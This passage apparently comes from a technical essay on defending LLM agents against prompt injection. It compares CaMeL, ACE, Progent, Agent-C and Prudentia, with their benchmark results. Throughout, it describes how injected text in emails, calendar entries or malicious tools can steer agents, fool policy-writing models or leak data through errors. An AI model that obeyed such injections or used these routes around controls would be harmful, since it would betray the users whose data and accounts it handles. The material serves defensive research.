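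In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model can read the results of its tool calls, but only after it has turned the user's request into a fixed list of calls. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to a boss called John Doe, the plan is to read the calendar and then write an email to John Doe's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the whole body of the email. The recipient is safe only because the plan already contains the address. If the model had to fill in the address after reading the calendar, the entry could change that too.

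"Archive the newsletters" is awkward for this pattern, because the number of archive commands depends on the inbox. A program with loops and conditions can handle it. CaMeL, a 2025 system whose authors include two of AgentDojo's creators, has a model translate the request into such a program before it reads any untrusted data. Written this way, the request about the invoice might become:

```
messages = read_inbox()
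number   = quarantined_model("Which message is the invoice?", messages)
forward(number, "Anna")
```

An attacker can influence "number" but not "Anna", so he has the same choice of messages as under the 21-command grammar. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may read it, and an interpreter checks these records at every tool call. If Anna weren't allowed to read the salary letter, the interpreter could block the last line even after the quarantined model had picked the wrong message.

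CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent, according to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. This is a small loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model resisting injections. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, add that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, and that its developers demonstrated two ways to leak information from it. In one, the attacker triggers an error that reveals something about private data, without needing the program to send the data anywhere.

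These designs trust the tools' descriptions. Li, Mallick and colleagues, in *ACE*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, assume that an attacker may have written some of the agent's apps, including their names, descriptions and schemas. ACE therefore plans in two stages:

1. A model reads only the user's request and writes an abstract plan. For a request to email a file to someone, the plan calls for a file reader and an email sender without naming any installed app.
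2. The system matches each abstract step to an installed app. Software then checks the completed plan against the user's rules about which apps may receive which information, and rejects plans that break them.

The apps then run in the order the plan sets, isolated from each other. ACE stopped every attack in two standard benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and scored above 80 percent on a test of ordinary tool use. However, the plan can't ensure that a malicious app returns correct data. An attacker who controls the file reader can still choose what the email contains, though not where it is sent.

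### Rules that change as the agent learns more

Some requests can't be planned in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent doesn't know which tools it needs until it reads the list. The task is to send a Slack message summarising recent emails, one of which contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The list and the injection both arrive as email text, and both require tools that the original request didn't mention.

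Progent handles this with a policy that it can update. A language model reads the request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary software checks every call against these rules and blocks anything they don't allow. After a tool returns new information, the model may propose a new policy. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, then compares the old policy P with the new one, P′:

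```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)    the new policy allows nothing extra: apply it automatically
otherwise       the new policy allows something extra: ask for approval
```

In the example, adding the Slack tool requires approval. When the agent later learns the user's Slack name, the system can limit messages to that name without asking for approval. If the injection gets the model to propose adding the tool for sending email, the solver detects that this would expand the set of permitted calls. The set therefore can never grow without approval, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the rules.

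A new policy can be wrong even if it permits nothing the old one didn't. If the current rules let the agent send Slack messages to anyone, an attacker could get the model to write a policy that allows messages only to the attacker's account. The solver would accept this policy because it adds no permissions, but the agent could no longer message the correct recipient.

With GPT-4o, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent and kept task completion about the same. Without updates to the initial policy, the attack success rate was 2.5 percent. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

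Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0 percent rate with software that approved every expansion of permissions, to imitate a careless user. The result therefore came from the rules the model wrote, not from the guarantee that permissions never grow without approval. Refusing all expansions lowered the rate further, and a careful human reviewer, who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients, for example, brought it to zero.

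The evaluation of Progent left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a particular hotel, because Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent doesn't cover attacks on the agent's written answers, and that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong when writing them by hand.

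Progent uses JSON Schema for its rules, so a developer could in principle compile the current policy into a grammar and mask forbidden calls during decoding instead of rejecting them afterwards.

### Rules over sequences of commands

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the sequence of an agent's actions while the model is writing a tool call. One of its rules for an online shop is that an agent may look up an order only after it has identified the customer and confirmed that the order is theirs. Another allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. To check this, Agent-C queries the shop's records through functions that the tool developers provide.

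The same language could stop the mail assistant from giving Ben both the salaries and the names that go with them. In Agent-C's notation, slightly simplified, the rule would be:

```
not Seq( forward(message = a, to = x),  a == 6,
         forward(message = b, to = y),  b == 11 and y == x )
```

This rule forbids sending message 11 to anyone who has already received message 6. A second rule would cover the opposite order. The developer would have to know in advance which messages are dangerous together, or have a trustworthy program that can identify them.

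Agent-C applies the token mask's test, whether an allowed continuation exists, to whole commands. If h is the history of the session so far, the permitted next commands are:

```
C(h) = { c : hcs satisfies the rules for some further sequence s }
```

If a proposed call fails the test, Agent-C goes back to the start of the call and samples again. With commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available, it has to request a whole new call. After a limited number of attempts, it records an error so that the model doesn't have to choose between forbidden calls.

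Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with company policy 77.4 percent of the time and GPT-5 83.7 percent. With it, both complied 100 percent of the time. The share of tasks they completed without breaking a policy also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. Enforcing rules can therefore make an agent more useful when breaking them counts as failure.

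Agent-C also prevented all harm in 34 scenarios with a malicious customer, such as one who wants to cancel somebody else's order. Claude without protection caused harm in over 20 percent of the shop scenarios. The rules already prohibited what these customers wanted, so the lack of harm mainly confirms that Agent-C enforces its rules. None of the scenarios involved instructions planted in data.

The developer writes Agent-C's rules before any request arrives, so an attacker can't alter them, but the rules also don't reflect what a particular user wants. A developer can write "Refund only to the original payment method" in advance because it applies to every customer, but a system like Progent would have to generate "Send only to Anna" because it applies to a single request.

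### Attacks adapted to the defence

Most of these results come from benchmarks with fixed attack texts, but an attacker who knows the defence can write more effective ones. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and others in which adapted attacks defeated most of twelve published defences more than 90 percent of the time. Those defences worked by training the model, changing its prompt or detecting suspicious text, and the attack success rates first reported for many of them were near zero. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) presents three adaptive attacks that significantly raised success rates against particular agent defences.

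In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether enforcement outside the model holds up better. They discuss CaMeL, FIDES and several other systems but tested only Progent. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, ran the agent and also wrote Progent's policies. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, combined them with every injected goal, and ran the experiment three times. The adapted attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to try to get Progent's policy model to add it to the rules.

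| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adapted attack, but that attack may have been weak. It did worse on average than the standard one, probably because the milder wording meant to fool the policy model also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The office tasks were no test of Progent, since the agent ignored those injections even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds this kind of protection, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. They also didn't try an attack that uses only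 permitted actions, which they list as their next experiment.

Progent's drawbacks were much larger here than in Shi and colleagues' tests. With it, the agent completed about two fifths fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A small model probably writes worse policies than GPT-4o, which would explain at least part of the drop in completed tasks.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AutoDojo*, published in the same month, with ten defences and five models. Their attacker is a language model that repeatedly rewrites the injected text. It is given only the success rate of each version, not which defence the agent has. On an agent with GPT-4o-mini, five defences stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks, but only Progent also stopped nearly all of the rewritten ones. PIGuard, a program that detects injections, blocked every fixed attack but let through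 28.0 percent of the rewritten ones.

Progent doesn't have to recognise an injection, so an attacker gains less by wording one better. The attacker has to get Progent's rules changed or reach the goal with calls the rules already allow. Progent passed two tests, which is encouraging, but the results do not apply to CaMeL, ACE or Agent-C, which have different weak points.

Ma and colleagues also sorted user requests by how much they leave open. Some specify the action and all its details, some specify the action but leave the agent to read details from data, and some tell the agent to follow whatever instructions a text contains. Attacks succeeded far more often with the last kind. "Do what Carla's email asks" is such a request, and its grammar still has all 141 commands because a developer can't derive a narrow grammar from a request that doesn't specify the action.

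### How often the agent has to ask

When a rule blocks a command, the system can abandon the task or ask the user. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons made strict defences look worse than they are. In those comparisons, researchers counted a protected agent's task as failed if any command broke a policy, and compared the result with that of an unprotected agent that could do anything. On that basis, protection lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. But many real agents already ask for approval before every consequential action, and a system that can tell which actions are safe doesn't need to ask as often.

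They propose two measures. Let v(t) be the number of commands in task t that fail the policy check and therefore need approval:

```
approval load = the sum of v(t) over all tasks the agent completes
TCR@k         = the share of all tasks it completes with v(t) ≤ k
```

TCR@k, where TCR stands for task completion rate, is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most k approvals, so TCR@0 counts only tasks completed with none. Suppose the mail assistant needs approval whenever text from strangers has influenced an archive command. Archiving the three newsletters then takes three approvals, so the task counts toward TCR@3 but not TCR@2.

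Kolluri and colleagues compared agents on AgentDojo. Tracking untrusted data and checking policies, rather than asking before every consequential action, cut the approval load by up to a factor of 1.5 with no loss in completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and also tells the model the policies so it can choose steps that comply. Compared with FIDES, it completed up to 9 percent more tasks without approval and reduced the approval load by up to a factor of 1.9. It needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks in which the right actions never depend on untrusted data.

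These measures count interruptions and don't show how well people respond to them. Kolluri and colleagues ran the tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every command in a successful run. Fewer requests could make users pay more attention to each one, but the researchers didn't test this.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole text instead of approving individual commands. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement lets the agent carry out all ten without asking about each one. But the endorsement covers everything in the email, so if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user overlooks it, the agent can carry that one out too.
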